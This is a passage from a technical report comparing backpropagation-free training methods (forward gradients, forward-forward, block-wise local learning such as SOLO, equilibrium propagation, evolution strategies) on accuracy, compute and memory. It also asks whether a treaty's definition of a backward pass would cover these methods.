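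Finally, forward mode, like backpropagation, needs a derivative rule for every operation. It is therefore poorly suited to EGGROLL's integer-only network, and it can't differentiate a reward that only records whether an answer is right. It could in principle differentiate the loss that GRPO builds from such rewards, because that loss depends smoothly on the probabilities the model gives to its tokens.

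### The first tests

Baydin and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Forward gradients usually reached backpropagation's best validation loss in about half the time backpropagation took, and in about a fifth of the time in one experiment.

These results depended on very low learning rates, between 0.00002 and 0.0002, which were the same for both methods. With steps that small, noise does little harm, so backpropagation's exact gradient gives it little advantage. A larger learning rate would probably have helped backpropagation more. Panchal and colleagues ran a different small test with a learning rate of 0.001 and the AdamW optimizer. After 200 steps, the forward-gradient network's validation error was 95 times as high as backpropagation's.

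The MNIST tests also showed no memory saving, even with 100 layers. Each layer had about a million weights but produced only about 65,000 activations per batch, so discarding the activations could save little memory.

### Fewer dimensions to guess

*Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022) reduced the noise by perturbing the activations instead of the weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but the program perturbs only the outputs. Forward mode gives the slope of the loss along a random change in those outputs, and multiplying that slope by each output's change gives an estimated slope for that output. The program then multiplies each output's slope by the layer's inputs to get the slopes for the weights, as backpropagation does. Compared with perturbing the weights, this divides the variance of the estimate by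 roughly the number of inputs, here 1,000, but it requires the program to store activations.

They also divided the network into parts with separate losses, which reduces the noise in the same way as SOMA's separate experts. Ren and colleagues split the network by depth, by image patch and by groups of channels within a layer, which gave one of their larger networks about a quarter of a million losses. The table shows test errors in percent on MNIST and two harder image collections, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and ImageNet with 1,000:

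| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2.4 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| Backpropagation within each part, local losses | 2.8 | 33.8 | 54.4 |
| Forward gradient, perturbing weights | 8.6 | 56.0 | 97.7 |
| Forward gradient, perturbing activations | 3.8 | 59.7 | 98.8 |
| Forward gradient, perturbing activations, local losses | 2.6 | 30.7 | 58.4 |

On ImageNet, forward gradients worked only when training combined perturbed activations with local losses. Perturbing activations without local losses did little better than guessing, and so did perturbing weights with local losses. Most of the combination's remaining gap to backpropagation came from the local losses rather than from noise in the gradient estimates, since exact gradients with the same losses still gave an error of 54.4%.

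The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive than it looks. Backpropagation fitted the training images perfectly but did poorly on new ones, because Ren and colleagues trained without altered copies of the images, a standard protection against overfitting. In a later study, a conventional network trained with backpropagation had an error of about 12%. The largest network Ren and colleagues tested was the ImageNet one, with 17.3 million weights.

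Another remedy is to choose better directions, but changing only the type of random number barely reduces the error. *Can Forward Gradient Match Backpropagation?* (2023) cites a proof that directions made of +1s and −1s give the best unbiased estimate, but their relative squared error is still d − 1, compared with d + 1 for normally distributed numbers.

Larger gains require biased estimates, which are no longer right on average. Wang and colleagues build on a method that passes random noise back through the weights of the next layer, which steers the guess towards directions that layer responds to. They keep only the strongest of those directions and weight them equally. In a network with 128-unit layers, about 10 directions captured most of the true gradient. But on MNIST-1D, a miniature dataset, training accuracy rose only from 31.2% to 32.4% in a run too short to converge. They report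 a larger advantage for wider networks, though all their tests were small.

### A language model from scratch

In *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (July 2026), Qin and Huang trained a 16-million-weight transformer from random weights on 119 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Their method calculates the output layer's derivatives exactly, much as Chaubard and colleagues did in SOMA, and uses forward gradients only for the layers below. The output layer held about 80% of the weights, so calculating its derivatives exactly removed most of the noise in the gradient estimate.

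They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 150 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 150 equally likely tokens. The forward-gradient runs in the table used four directions per update:

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, tuned AdamW | 76 |
| Backpropagation, Adam | 150 |
| Counts of neighbouring token pairs, no neural network | 198 |
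| Exact output layer, forward gradients below, small steps | 387 |
| Exact output layer, random frozen layers below | 668 |
| Exact output layer, forward gradients below, full steps | 1,733 |
| Forward gradients for all weights | 2,885 |

Training the lower layers with full-size steps gave worse results than leaving them random. Qin and Huang attribute this to Adam, which gives each weight a step of about the usual size even when its estimated slope is almost entirely noise. Multiplying the steps in those layers by 0.03 brought the perplexity down to 387, and a later test with 0.1 gave 365. The model still predicted text worse than a table of how often one token follows another. Each training step took 3.2 times as long as with backpropagation, although peak memory was 35% lower. Qin and Huang ran each language-model experiment only once.

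Computing the output layer's gradient exactly brought forward gradients much closer to backpropagation, but that layer held most of the model's weights. In a larger transformer, the other layers hold most of the weights, so the same method would remove less of the noise.

### Fine-tuning models with billions of weights

Panchal and colleagues made the broadest comparison on large models. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, in percent:

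| Task | Before | Two forward passes | Forward gradient | Best forward-gradient variant | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 23.5 | 73.6 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 94.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 51.6 | 57.1 | 60.7 | 70.3 | 88.3 |
| Reading questions (MultiRC) | 52.8 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 85.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 40.5 | 54.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.1 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

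Forward gradients beat the two-pass method on every task, by 1 to 7 points. Panchal and colleagues attribute this to the slope being exact. The best variants averaged several estimates before each update, using different directions or different batches. Averaging improved accuracy but still left it 3 to 18 points below backpropagation, and averaging over 200 batches made training about 15 times slower. Tests on other models suggested that the gap to backpropagation widens as models get larger.

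Adaptive optimizers made training unstable here too. On GSM8K, the measured slopes stayed between −50 and 50 with plain SGD but spiked to 8 to 10 times that size with AdamW. Large slopes produced large updates, which increased the weights and made later slopes larger still, and some runs broke down completely. Switching to SGD isn't a general solution, because Qin and Huang's model learned almost nothing with it.

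*Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) describes a related method that uses no random directions. It updates only the late layers of a pretrained model, using an approximate gradient calculated from the model's output. The paper reports training 2.7 to 3.2 times faster than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. The approximation works only where it aligns with the true gradient, which the paper checks layer by layer on six models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

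### Derivatives without a backward pass

A backward-pass test misses forward gradients even though the program calculates derivatives of the loss and uses them to change the weights.

The test would miss a forward-mode training run even if the run used the exact gradient instead of an approximation. Baydin and colleagues note that forward mode can produce the exact gradient if it runs once for each weight, with a direction that changes only that weight. This is impractical for large models, but the updates would match those of backpropagation apart from rounding.

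Some of the improved versions include a small backward step. Qin and Huang pass the slope of the loss back through the output layer, and Wang and colleagues pass random noise back through one layer at a time. Neither method carries an error signal back through the whole network, so a test that required this would cover neither. A test that counted any backward derivative calculation would cover Qin and Huang's method.

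The term "forward gradient" is also used for different kinds of methods. *SMELL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models across several devices, uses "forward-gradient estimate" for a calculation based only on loss values, which is a zeroth-order method by the definitions used here. A treaty that listed "forward gradients" by name would need to define the term.

*Moonwalk* is a harder case because its weight gradients are exact. It first runs a backward pass to find how the loss depends on the network's input, then reconstructs the weight gradients in a forward sweep. It matched backpropagation's running time and trained networks more than twice as deep in the same memory. A definition that requires only that the program work back through every layer would cover it, but one that requires the backward pass itself to produce the weight gradients might not.

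## Forward-forward training and other local learning rules

A forward gradient is noisy because it estimates millions of slopes from one random direction. Local learning rules avoid that problem by giving each layer, or each block of layers, its own signal to learn from. Ren and colleagues combined the two ideas by adding local losses to forward gradients. The results depend heavily on how finely the rule divides the network. Forward-forward, the best-known rule, trains one layer at a time and falls further behind backpropagation as networks grow. Training in large blocks works much better. In 2026 it produced a language model with 2 billion weights that performed nearly as well as one trained with backpropagation, but each block ran its own backward pass.

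### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's algorithm trains each layer to tell correct pairs of images and labels from incorrect ones. Adamson (2025), in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, describes the version for MNIST's handwritten digits. In outline, it works like this:

1. Write the correct label into an image. MNIST digits have a black border, so the first ten pixels can stand for the ten digits, and the program lights up the right one. This is a positive example.
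2. Make a negative example by lighting up a wrong pixel on the same image.
3. Run both examples through the first layer and calculate the *goodness* of each, which is the sum of the layer's squared activations.
4. Compare each goodness with a threshold. The layer counts an example as positive if its goodness is above the threshold.
5. Change the layer's weights to raise the goodness of the positive example and lower that of the negative one.
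6. Rescale the activations to a standard length and pass them to the next layer, which repeats the process from step 3.

Without the rescaling, the next layer could separate the examples just by the size of its inputs and would learn nothing new. To classify an unlabelled image, the program tries all ten labels and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss for a single layer as:

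loss = −log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

where G⁺ and G⁻ are the goodness of the positive and negative examples, θ is the threshold, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has one neuron with three inputs: an image pixel, the pixel for the correct label and the pixel for a wrong label. Its weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the threshold is 3. The positive example (1, 1, 0) gives an activation of 2 and a goodness of 4. The negative example (1, 0, 1) gives an activation of 1.5 and a goodness of 2.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the weights to about 1.01, 1.11 and 0.40. This raises the goodness of the positive example to 4.49 and lowers that of the negative example to 2.00. The weight on the image pixel hardly changes because the two examples push it in opposite directions.

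The forward-forward update uses the derivative of the layer's goodness with respect to each weight. This derivative is twice the neuron's activation times the input on that weight, so the program can calculate it from numbers already present at the layer. The program sends no derivatives to the layer below.

Hinton's fully connected networks misclassified about 1.4% of the MNIST test digits. His locally connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image or previous layer, reached about 59% accuracy on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) puts that about 35 percentage points below convolutional networks trained with backpropagation. Some of the difference must come from the network architecture, since Hinton's networks were not convolutional.

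Some later papers report gains over a baseline weaker than Hinton's original result. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning* (Beigzad and Verma, 2026) reports raising MNIST accuracy from 92% to 94.45%, which is still below Hinton's result.

Depth was an early problem. Adamson trained networks with 2 to 32 layers, repeating each setup 30 times, and found that deeper layers started to improve later than shallow ones. A layer at a given depth took about as long to improve in a network with few layers as in one with many. Each layer depends on what the layers below it have learned and does not benefit from the layers above.

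### Other signals for training a layer

*Supervised layer-wise losses* drop the negative examples and train each layer to predict the correct label. In Mono-Forward, each layer converts its activations into one score per class and applies the usual classification loss to those scores, with a derivative inside the layer. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) does something similar, using a fixed random matrix to turn squared activations from different parts of the image into class scores. The researchers call the method forward-forward, but it no longer compares correct and incorrect examples. They reached 51.6% accuracy on ImageNet, their largest task. Language models trained this way are larger still, but they use blocks of several layers.

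*Direct feedback alignment* sends the error at the network's output directly to every layer, through a different fixed random matrix for each. Each layer multiplies what it receives by the slope of its own activation function, so it takes a derivative, but no error passes from one layer to the next. In 2020 Julien Launay and colleagues applied the method to recommender systems and a transformer language model, but the language model did much worse than one trained with backpropagation. Work on scaling the method continues, for instance in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026).

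*Target propagation* gives each layer a set of activations to aim for instead of an error. Older versions learn an approximate inverse of each layer and use these inverses to carry targets down from the output. As-Saquib, Abeer and colleagues (2025), in *Forward Target Propagation*, replaced this with a second forward pass. A fixed random matrix G projects the correct output y and the actual output h_L to the first hidden layer, whose target is:

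target = σ(Gy) − σ(Gh_L) + h₁

Here σ is the network's activation function and h₁ is the layer's current activation. If the output is already correct, the first two terms cancel and the target is the current activation. The program then runs this target forward through the ordinary weights to produce targets for the later layers. Each layer reduces the squared distance to its target, using a derivative computed within the layer. As-Saquib and colleagues tested networks on image datasets up to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In 2022 Maxence Ernoult and colleagues applied an older form of target propagation to a version of ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

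*Predictive coding* comes from neuroscience. Each layer predicts the activations of the next, and the network has an *energy* equal to half the sum of the squared prediction errors. During training, the program fixes the output at the correct answer or pulls it toward that answer, then adjusts all the activations until the energy stops falling. Each layer then changes its weights to reduce its own remaining error. The activation adjustments use derivatives and depend on errors in the layer above.

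*Equilibrium propagation* is a more general method for any system that settles into a state of minimum energy, including some physical circuits. It nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, lets the system settle again, and estimates the gradient from the change in how the energy depends on each weight. A physical circuit settles by itself, so no program has to calculate how the error spreads. So far, experimenters have trained only very small physical systems this way.

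The small network from the start of this report, with an input of 2 and weights of 0.5 and 3, shows how the two methods fit together. Its activations are 1 and 3, the correct output is 1, and the true gradient is (12, 2). With a nudge of strength 0.01 toward the correct output, the activations settle at about 0.945 and 2.818, leaving prediction errors of −0.055 and −0.018. Multiplying each error by the input to its layer, reversing the sign and dividing by 0.01 gives a gradient estimate of about (10.9, 1.7). A nudge away from the correct output gives (13.3, 2.4), and the average of the two is (12.1, 2.0). Smaller nudges bring the estimate closer to the true gradient.

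Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, used this two-sided nudge to train a 10-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet, the largest task so far for either predictive coding or equilibrium propagation. The correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.2% of the test images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. The experiment ran on ordinary GPUs, which had to simulate the settling in repeated steps, and Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether other hardware could do it efficiently.

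### The 2026 scaling tests

Earlier forward-forward results were hard to interpret because a large performance gap with backpropagation could mean either that the approach was limited or that the version tested was weak. Chen therefore built a stronger version, DTG-FF. Like Gong and colleagues' method, it trains each convolutional layer to predict the label from squared activations. It also learns how strongly to scale the signal in each layer and combines features from several layers for the final prediction.

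For the main comparison, Chen used backpropagation to train the same seven-layer convolutional backbone, with the same training settings and an extra output at each layer. DTG-FF reached 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and backpropagation reached 93.7%. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 67.3% and 73.2%, so the gap grew from 2.4 to 5.9 points. A repeat with a different random seed gave almost the same gaps. These gaps may understate backpropagation's lead, since a simpler backpropagation version with a single output reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10. Chen also used the best test score during training for each method, which inflates both methods' scores.

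The paper's title refers to a different result on artificial data. Chen had a small random network label 20,000 made-up inputs and trained other networks to reproduce the labels. As the number of classes rose from 5 to 50, DTG-FF went from 0.2 points behind backpropagation to 2 points ahead. On real images, more classes had the opposite effect. Chen's explanation is that adding classes to the artificial task mostly adds outputs, while adding classes to a photo collection also means telling similar things apart. A check on CIFAR-100 fits this explanation. DTG-FF trailed backpropagation by 8.0 points when the networks sorted the images into 20 broad groups and by 11.4 points with the full 100 classes, but Chen stopped both runs well before they had finished improving.

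Chen also reports a "real-data ceiling" on larger images. DTG-FF reached 49.4% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 75.6% for a network that had learned its features by backpropagation without labels. This evidence is weaker because the two networks had different designs and Chen did not train the DTG-FF network with backpropagation for comparison. The paper's results table also lists a later forward-forward method, BiCovG, that reached 73.0% on the same classes with a deeper network. That suggests 49.4% was a limit of DTG-FF, not of layer-by-layer training in general.

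Wu and colleagues tested whether the gap depends on depth and on the kind of local signal. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 95–96% with networks of 18, 24 and 56 layers. Methods that trained each layer on the labels scored about 5 to 8 points lower, in line with Chen's results. Methods that kept the original idea of raising and lowering goodness reached 31–42%.

They then took a 12-layer network and divided it into blocks, keeping a goodness objective but letting gradients flow within each block. The table shows the best accuracy in percent:

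| Division of the 12 layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0 |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1 |
| 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6 |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2 |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2 |
| 1 block of 12 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7 |

Dividing the network into twelve blocks rather than one accounts for about 26 points of the 33-point gap. The other 7 points come from the goodness objective, since they remain when all 12 layers form a single block and gradients run through the whole network.

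Wu and colleagues also pretrained transformers from random weights on web text, with about 20 tokens per weight. The local cross-entropy method in the table trains every layer to predict the next token. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better:

| Weights | Backpropagation | Local cross-entropy | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
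| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward had stopped improving by the largest model size. Local cross-entropy kept improving but fell further behind backpropagation, with a perplexity 20% higher in the smallest model and 50% higher in the largest. The larger models were also deeper, going from 2 layers to 12, so the results don't show whether the gap would still grow with size if the number of separately trained pieces stayed the same.

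Wu and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that all the layers learn at once, so each layer above the first learns from inputs that keep changing as the layers below it change. They prove that, under certain conditions, training converges quickly at first but only to within some distance of the best result. The proof puts an upper limit on that distance and doesn't show that there must be a gap, but a small model did level off in this way.

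The second cause is that responses to different inputs become more similar in deeper layers. Once two images produce nearly the same activations, training on a local goodness score does little to separate them again. Backpropagation pushes the network to separate them, because confusing them raises the loss at the output. In the 12-layer experiment, the error signals reaching a layer covered about 2 independent directions with forward-forward and 32 with backpropagation, by the same kind of measure as the participation ratio. When Wu and colleagues spread the updates evenly over all directions in a smaller network, forward-forward's accuracy rose from 47% to 58%. Backpropagation was still 21 points ahead, so the narrow updates explain only part of the gap.

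### Claims of scaling and energy savings

Gong and colleagues describe their ImageNet result as the first successful use of forward-forward training on that dataset. It shows that training one layer at a time can handle 1,000 classes. But the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 24.8% of the images, about twice the error of Kerjan and colleagues' backpropagation network. The network designs differ, so the training rule may not account for all of the gap in error.

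*Beyond Backpropagation* (Spyra, 2025) makes the strongest energy claim. Spyra compared Mono-Forward with backpropagation on the same fully connected networks, tuning the settings for both, and found that Mono-Forward was more accurate, used up to 41% less energy and finished up to 34% sooner. The result is more convincing because Spyra measured energy on the GPU instead of estimating it from operation counts. However, the networks were small, and fully connected networks are poorly suited to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the hardest tasks in the study. Spyra also found that the original forward-forward algorithm was inefficient and that methods without backpropagation don't always save memory.

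Chen's memory tests support the same conclusion. On a laptop GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory, DTG-FF used 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138 images per second. Backpropagation used 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157 images per second when it handled each batch in two halves, a standard technique. With local learning, memory use should hardly grow with depth, because a program can discard a layer's activations as soon as that layer has updated. The advantage of local learning is clearer for models so large that developers have to spread their layers over several chips.

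### Language models trained in blocks

Most of the progress on language models has come from dividing them into a few large blocks. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided transformers with 125 and 400 million weights into two or four blocks. Each block below the top one had a temporary output section, or head, that learned to predict the next token, and no gradient passed between blocks.

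With the simplest heads, the 125-million-weight model's loss was 0.046 nats higher than backpropagation's when the model was split into two blocks and 0.132 nats higher with four, making its perplexity about 5% and 14% worse. Wu and colleagues' model of nearly the same size, with all 12 layers trained separately, was 50% worse. The studies used different text and heads, but the gap grew with the number of separately trained parts, as it did in the 12-layer image network.

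Moon and colleagues noticed that the four blocks reached almost the same loss. The first block predicted the next token nearly as well as the whole model, so the later ones added little. They call this *representation myopia*, because a block's training doesn't favor features that would be useful to later blocks. Training the first block to predict two tokens ahead, as well as one, reduced the problem slightly. With that change and stronger heads, the gap for four blocks at 400 million weights fell to 0.062 nats. But the heads added 48% to the training compute, and the comparison gave both methods the same amount of text without adjusting for the extra compute.

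The best result comes from Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, who pretrained transformers with up to 2 billion weights. Their method trains a 24-layer model as follows:

1. Divide the layers into two or four blocks, and give each block except the last a temporary head with two transformer layers.
2. Run the text through the first block and its head to predict the next token.
3. Run a backward pass from that prediction through the head and the block, and update their weights.
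4. Pass the block's output to the next block, with no route for a gradient to return, and repeat.
5. In the last block, use the model's real output layer and update that as well.

In earlier methods, each head learned its own output layer, the large matrix that turns activations into scores for tens of thousands of tokens. SOLO instead gives every head a read-only copy of the model's real output layer from the previous step. The copy carries some information down from the top of the model, but because it contains weights rather than errors on the current text, no block has to wait for the blocks above it.

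Yin and colleagues trained every model on 15 billion tokens. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and, in brackets, average accuracy in percent on six standard tests:

| Weights | Backpropagation | SOLO, two blocks | SOLO, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.0 (41.5) | 29.1 (41.5) | 31.2 (41.0) |
| 1.3 billion | 21.6 (45.9) | 22.3 (45.4) | 23.6 (45.0) |
| 2 billion | 20.9 (46.1) | 21.6 (45.8) | 22.2 (45.3) |

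With four blocks, the perplexity gap to backpropagation narrowed from 11% to 6% as the models grew. Wu and colleagues found the opposite. The results probably differ because Yin and colleagues kept the number of blocks fixed. Yin and colleagues' result is stronger evidence than most of the pretraining results for zeroth-order methods, because the scores are averages over three runs and the baseline is a properly trained model of the same size.

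Sharing the output layer also brought the training signal closer to backpropagation's. In a 40-million-weight model, Yin and colleagues compared the gradient at each block's output with the one backpropagation would have produced. The cosine similarity was 0.70 with the shared layer and 0.52 with separate ones. For a model of similar size, a forward gradient's cosine similarity to the true gradient would be close to zero.

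The 2-billion-weight run took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a third of what Chaubard and colleagues used for their largest zeroth-order run, which produced a model with 8.44 million weights. SOLO's heads add 11–13% to the compute with two blocks, and more with four. At the same batch size per chip, the 2-billion-weight model also trained more slowly with SOLO than with backpropagation. SOLO was up to 1.44 times faster than backpropagation when Yin and colleagues spread a 96-layer model over eight GPUs and used the memory SOLO saved for larger batches.

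It is uncertain how far the result extends. The largest model was trained on 15 billion tokens, or 7.5 per weight, far fewer than developers normally use. But the gap stayed flat after the first 2 billion tokens in the runs Yin and colleagues tracked, which suggests longer training would not widen it much. They have not tested mixture-of-experts models, long texts or post-training.

In *Rethinking Local Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to post-training of existing models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They stopped the gradient halfway up the model. The upper half learned the task through fine-tuning or GRPO, and the lower half learned to reconstruct its own input so that it would keep its general features. With GRPO, the results nearly matched those of ordinary training.

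The method sometimes did better than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, lowered its score on school maths problems from 69.7% to 46.6%, while Shi and colleagues' method raised it to 72.1%. Part of the advantage probably comes from changing the model less, since ordinary fine-tuning did so much damage. Performance dropped sharply when Shi and colleagues instead trained the lower half of the model to predict the next token.

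### Short backward passes

SOLO still uses backpropagation, but within blocks of layers rather than through the whole network. With two blocks, one backward pass runs through a head and the lower 12 layers, and another runs through the upper 12. Together they calculate a slope for every weight, with about as much backward arithmetic as an ordinary training run. Shi and colleagues' method also runs one backward pass in each half of the model.

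Whether such a run meets a backward-pass test depends on how the test defines the pass. If the pass must go from a loss through every layer of the network, a single break puts the run outside the definition. If any backward calculation of gradients counts, the definition covers SOLO and probably forward-forward too, because forward-forward takes a derivative within each layer.

| Method | Path of the error signal | One pass back through every layer? | Derivatives within a layer or block? |
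|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-forward and layer-wise losses | Stays within one layer | No | Yes, in one layer |
| SOLO and other block-wise training | Down through each block | No | Yes, across many layers |
| Direct feedback alignment | From the output straight to each layer | No | Yes, in one layer |
| Forward target propagation | From the output to the first hidden layer, then forwards | No | Yes, in one layer |
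| Predictive coding | Down one layer at a time, over repeated steps | Arguable | Yes, between neighbouring layers |

Local training has come closest to backpropagation when it has kept long backward passes, which a broad definition would cover. In Wu and colleagues' image network, accuracy rose with every increase in block size, and language models lost less performance with two blocks than with four. Rules that confine derivatives to a single layer would be harder to cover, but they have not yet produced a competitive language model.

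Predictive coding is the hardest method in the table to classify. Its error signal eventually reaches every layer, and with a small enough nudge the updates match those of backpropagation, but the program never makes a single sweep from the loss to the input. Al Mubasher and Awad group equilibrium propagation with feedback alignment and target propagation as approximate or implicit gradient methods, separate from standard backpropagation. Whether a treaty covered any of these three would depend on its wording. Even a definition that covered any error signal travelling backwards would be hard to apply to equilibrium propagation in a physical circuit, because the signal would spread through the circuit without any program calculating it.

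## How much capability forward-only training adds per unit of compute

Forward-only methods vary widely in how much compute they need to match backpropagation. Training a model in two large blocks takes about a tenth more compute. Evolution strategies have needed roughly 4 to 11 times as much compute as GRPO to reach similar scores on narrow tasks, and zeroth-order pretraining has fallen far short of well-tuned backpropagation at every compute budget tried so far. A party that already holds a strong model could therefore improve it on particular tasks using forward passes alone, but could not build a new one that way.

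### Cost per token and number of tokens

A zeroth-order step with two forward passes takes about 4 FLOP per weight per token, against 6 for backpropagation, so it saves only a third. The total depends much more on how many tokens each method has to process:

relative compute = (ratio of FLOP per weight per token) × (ratio of tokens processed)

For MeZO on OPT-13B, the first ratio is 4/6 and the second is 64, which gives the earlier figure of about 43.

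ES uses 2 FLOP per weight for each token, compared with 8 or 10 for GRPO. But in the 100-update runs by Hoy and colleagues, ES generated about 15 times as many answers as GRPO. If GRPO uses 8 FLOP, ES used about 3.7 times as much compute overall (2/8 × 15), which matches the figure they report.

Forward-only training can lose even its one-third saving when the alternative is backpropagation with LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights, so the backward pass doesn't have to calculate their slopes, and a step takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, the same as two forward passes. Gradient checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which brings the total back up to about 6.

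FLOP counts also tend to make ES look faster than it is, because a chip usually does less arithmetic per second when it generates text one token at a time than when it processes a finished text. When Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal FLOP, ES had to generate four times as many answers, so it probably took longer.

### Memory savings

Much of the appeal of forward-only training is that it saves memory, but the size of the saving depends on the baseline. MeZO used a twelfth of the memory of ordinary fine-tuning with Adam. Panchal and colleagues found a much smaller saving over backpropagation with LoRA and checkpointing. On OPT-13B, two forward passes needed 9.0 gigabytes, compared with 14.4 for checkpointed backpropagation.

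The memory saving is larger in reinforcement learning when the alternative is GRPO training all the weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, calculate that their version of ES needs less than an eighth as much GPU memory as GRPO, because GRPO has to store gradients, optimizer state and activations as well as the weights. The activations can take up a lot of memory when training AI agents, which can produce very long records as they alternate between writing and using software tools.

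Forward-only training needs less memory, so more machines can do it, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. Someone with a few small GPUs might be able to fine-tune a model that wouldn't otherwise fit in memory. For a developer with plenty of large GPUs, the main effect would be extra computation.

### Supervised fine-tuning against a stronger baseline

Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation*, argued that earlier studies had made forward-only methods look too good by leaving out checkpointed backpropagation. In the 2026 version of the paper, they list the total compute each method used before its accuracy levelled off. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on sorting news articles by topic:

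| Method | Steps | Compute relative to backpropagation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpointed backpropagation | 1,500 | 1 | 94.2 |
| Two forward passes | 8,700 | 3.8 | 73.6 |
| Two forward passes, averaging 10 directions | 8,400 | 37 | 86.7 |
| Two forward passes, averaging over batches | 75,000 | 33 | 85.8 |
| Forward gradient | 4,800 | 3.2 | 80.5 |
| Forward gradient, averaging 10 directions | 9,600 | 64 | 86.2 |

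The paper's headline figure of 3.8 measures the compute needed to reach 73.6% accuracy, not the 94.2% that backpropagation reached. Averaging over 10 directions took nearly ten times more compute and raised accuracy by 13 points, but left it 7.5 points below backpropagation. None of the forward-only runs matched backpropagation, so the compute needed to do so is unknown and could be very high.

Panchal and colleagues trained only the smallest possible LoRA adapters, which should have helped the forward-only methods because it left far fewer slopes to estimate than tuning the whole model would. The gap between these methods and backpropagation widened when they trained more weights.

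The paper's running-time figures are less clear. It reports that checkpointed backpropagation converged 21% to 35% faster than the alternatives. But the zeroth-order run in the table took 5.8 times as many steps as backpropagation, and each step took about two thirds as long, which implies it ran nearly four times as long.

### Reinforcement learning at equal compute

ES comes closer to matching backpropagation when the training signal is a reward. With equal FLOP, Ba and colleagues' ES runs achieved 37% of GRPO's improvement on school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 56% with Llama-3.2-3B.

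Wang and colleagues compared the methods by GPU-hours instead. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to solve maths problems with software tools, and gave each method the GPU-hours that GRPO needed to reach its best validation score. Standard ES achieved 67% of GRPO's improvement, and their own method, CoPES, achieved 92%. They estimated the GPU-hours by timing 32 steps of GRPO and of CoPES and extrapolating, so the amounts of compute were only approximately equal.

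CoPES randomly divides the weights into four groups before each update. It changes only one group in each of the 40 copies and makes those changes twice as large as in standard ES, which keeps the overall size of the perturbation the same. It then combines the four groups' updates.

It isn't obvious why this helps. Each group has a quarter of the weights but only a quarter of the copies, so the error formula for random directions implies that the estimates are about as noisy as before. But the method makes each update about twice as long, because each group averages over 10 copies instead of 40. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger steps, which standard ES could also take.

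A more general reason for ES to do better with rewards than MeZO does with labelled examples is that learning from a reward seems to require changing much less of the model. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) cites a study of a method called TinyLoRA, in which reward-driven updates needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than supervised ones. A random search is more likely to find a useful change when only a few directions matter.

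### Costs compared

The table lists the main comparisons. "Measured" means the researchers calculated or recorded the relative compute or the totals it is based on. "Inferred" means the ratio comes from multiplying or dividing the steps, passes or GPU-hours they list.

| Use | Method and model | Cost relative to backpropagation | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Two forward passes, Llama 3.1 8B (Panchal and colleagues) | 3.8× | 73.6% accuracy, against 94.2% | Measured |
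| Supervised fine-tuning | Forward gradient, Llama 3.1 8B (Panchal and colleagues) | 3.2× | 80.5% accuracy, against 94.2% | Measured |
| Supervised fine-tuning | MeZO, OPT-13B (Malladi and colleagues) | About 43× | Ahead or within a point on 7 of 11 tasks | Inferred |
| Reinforcement learning | ES, Qwen3.5-4B (Wang and colleagues) | 1× in GPU-hours | 67% of GRPO's improvement | Measured, partly extrapolated |
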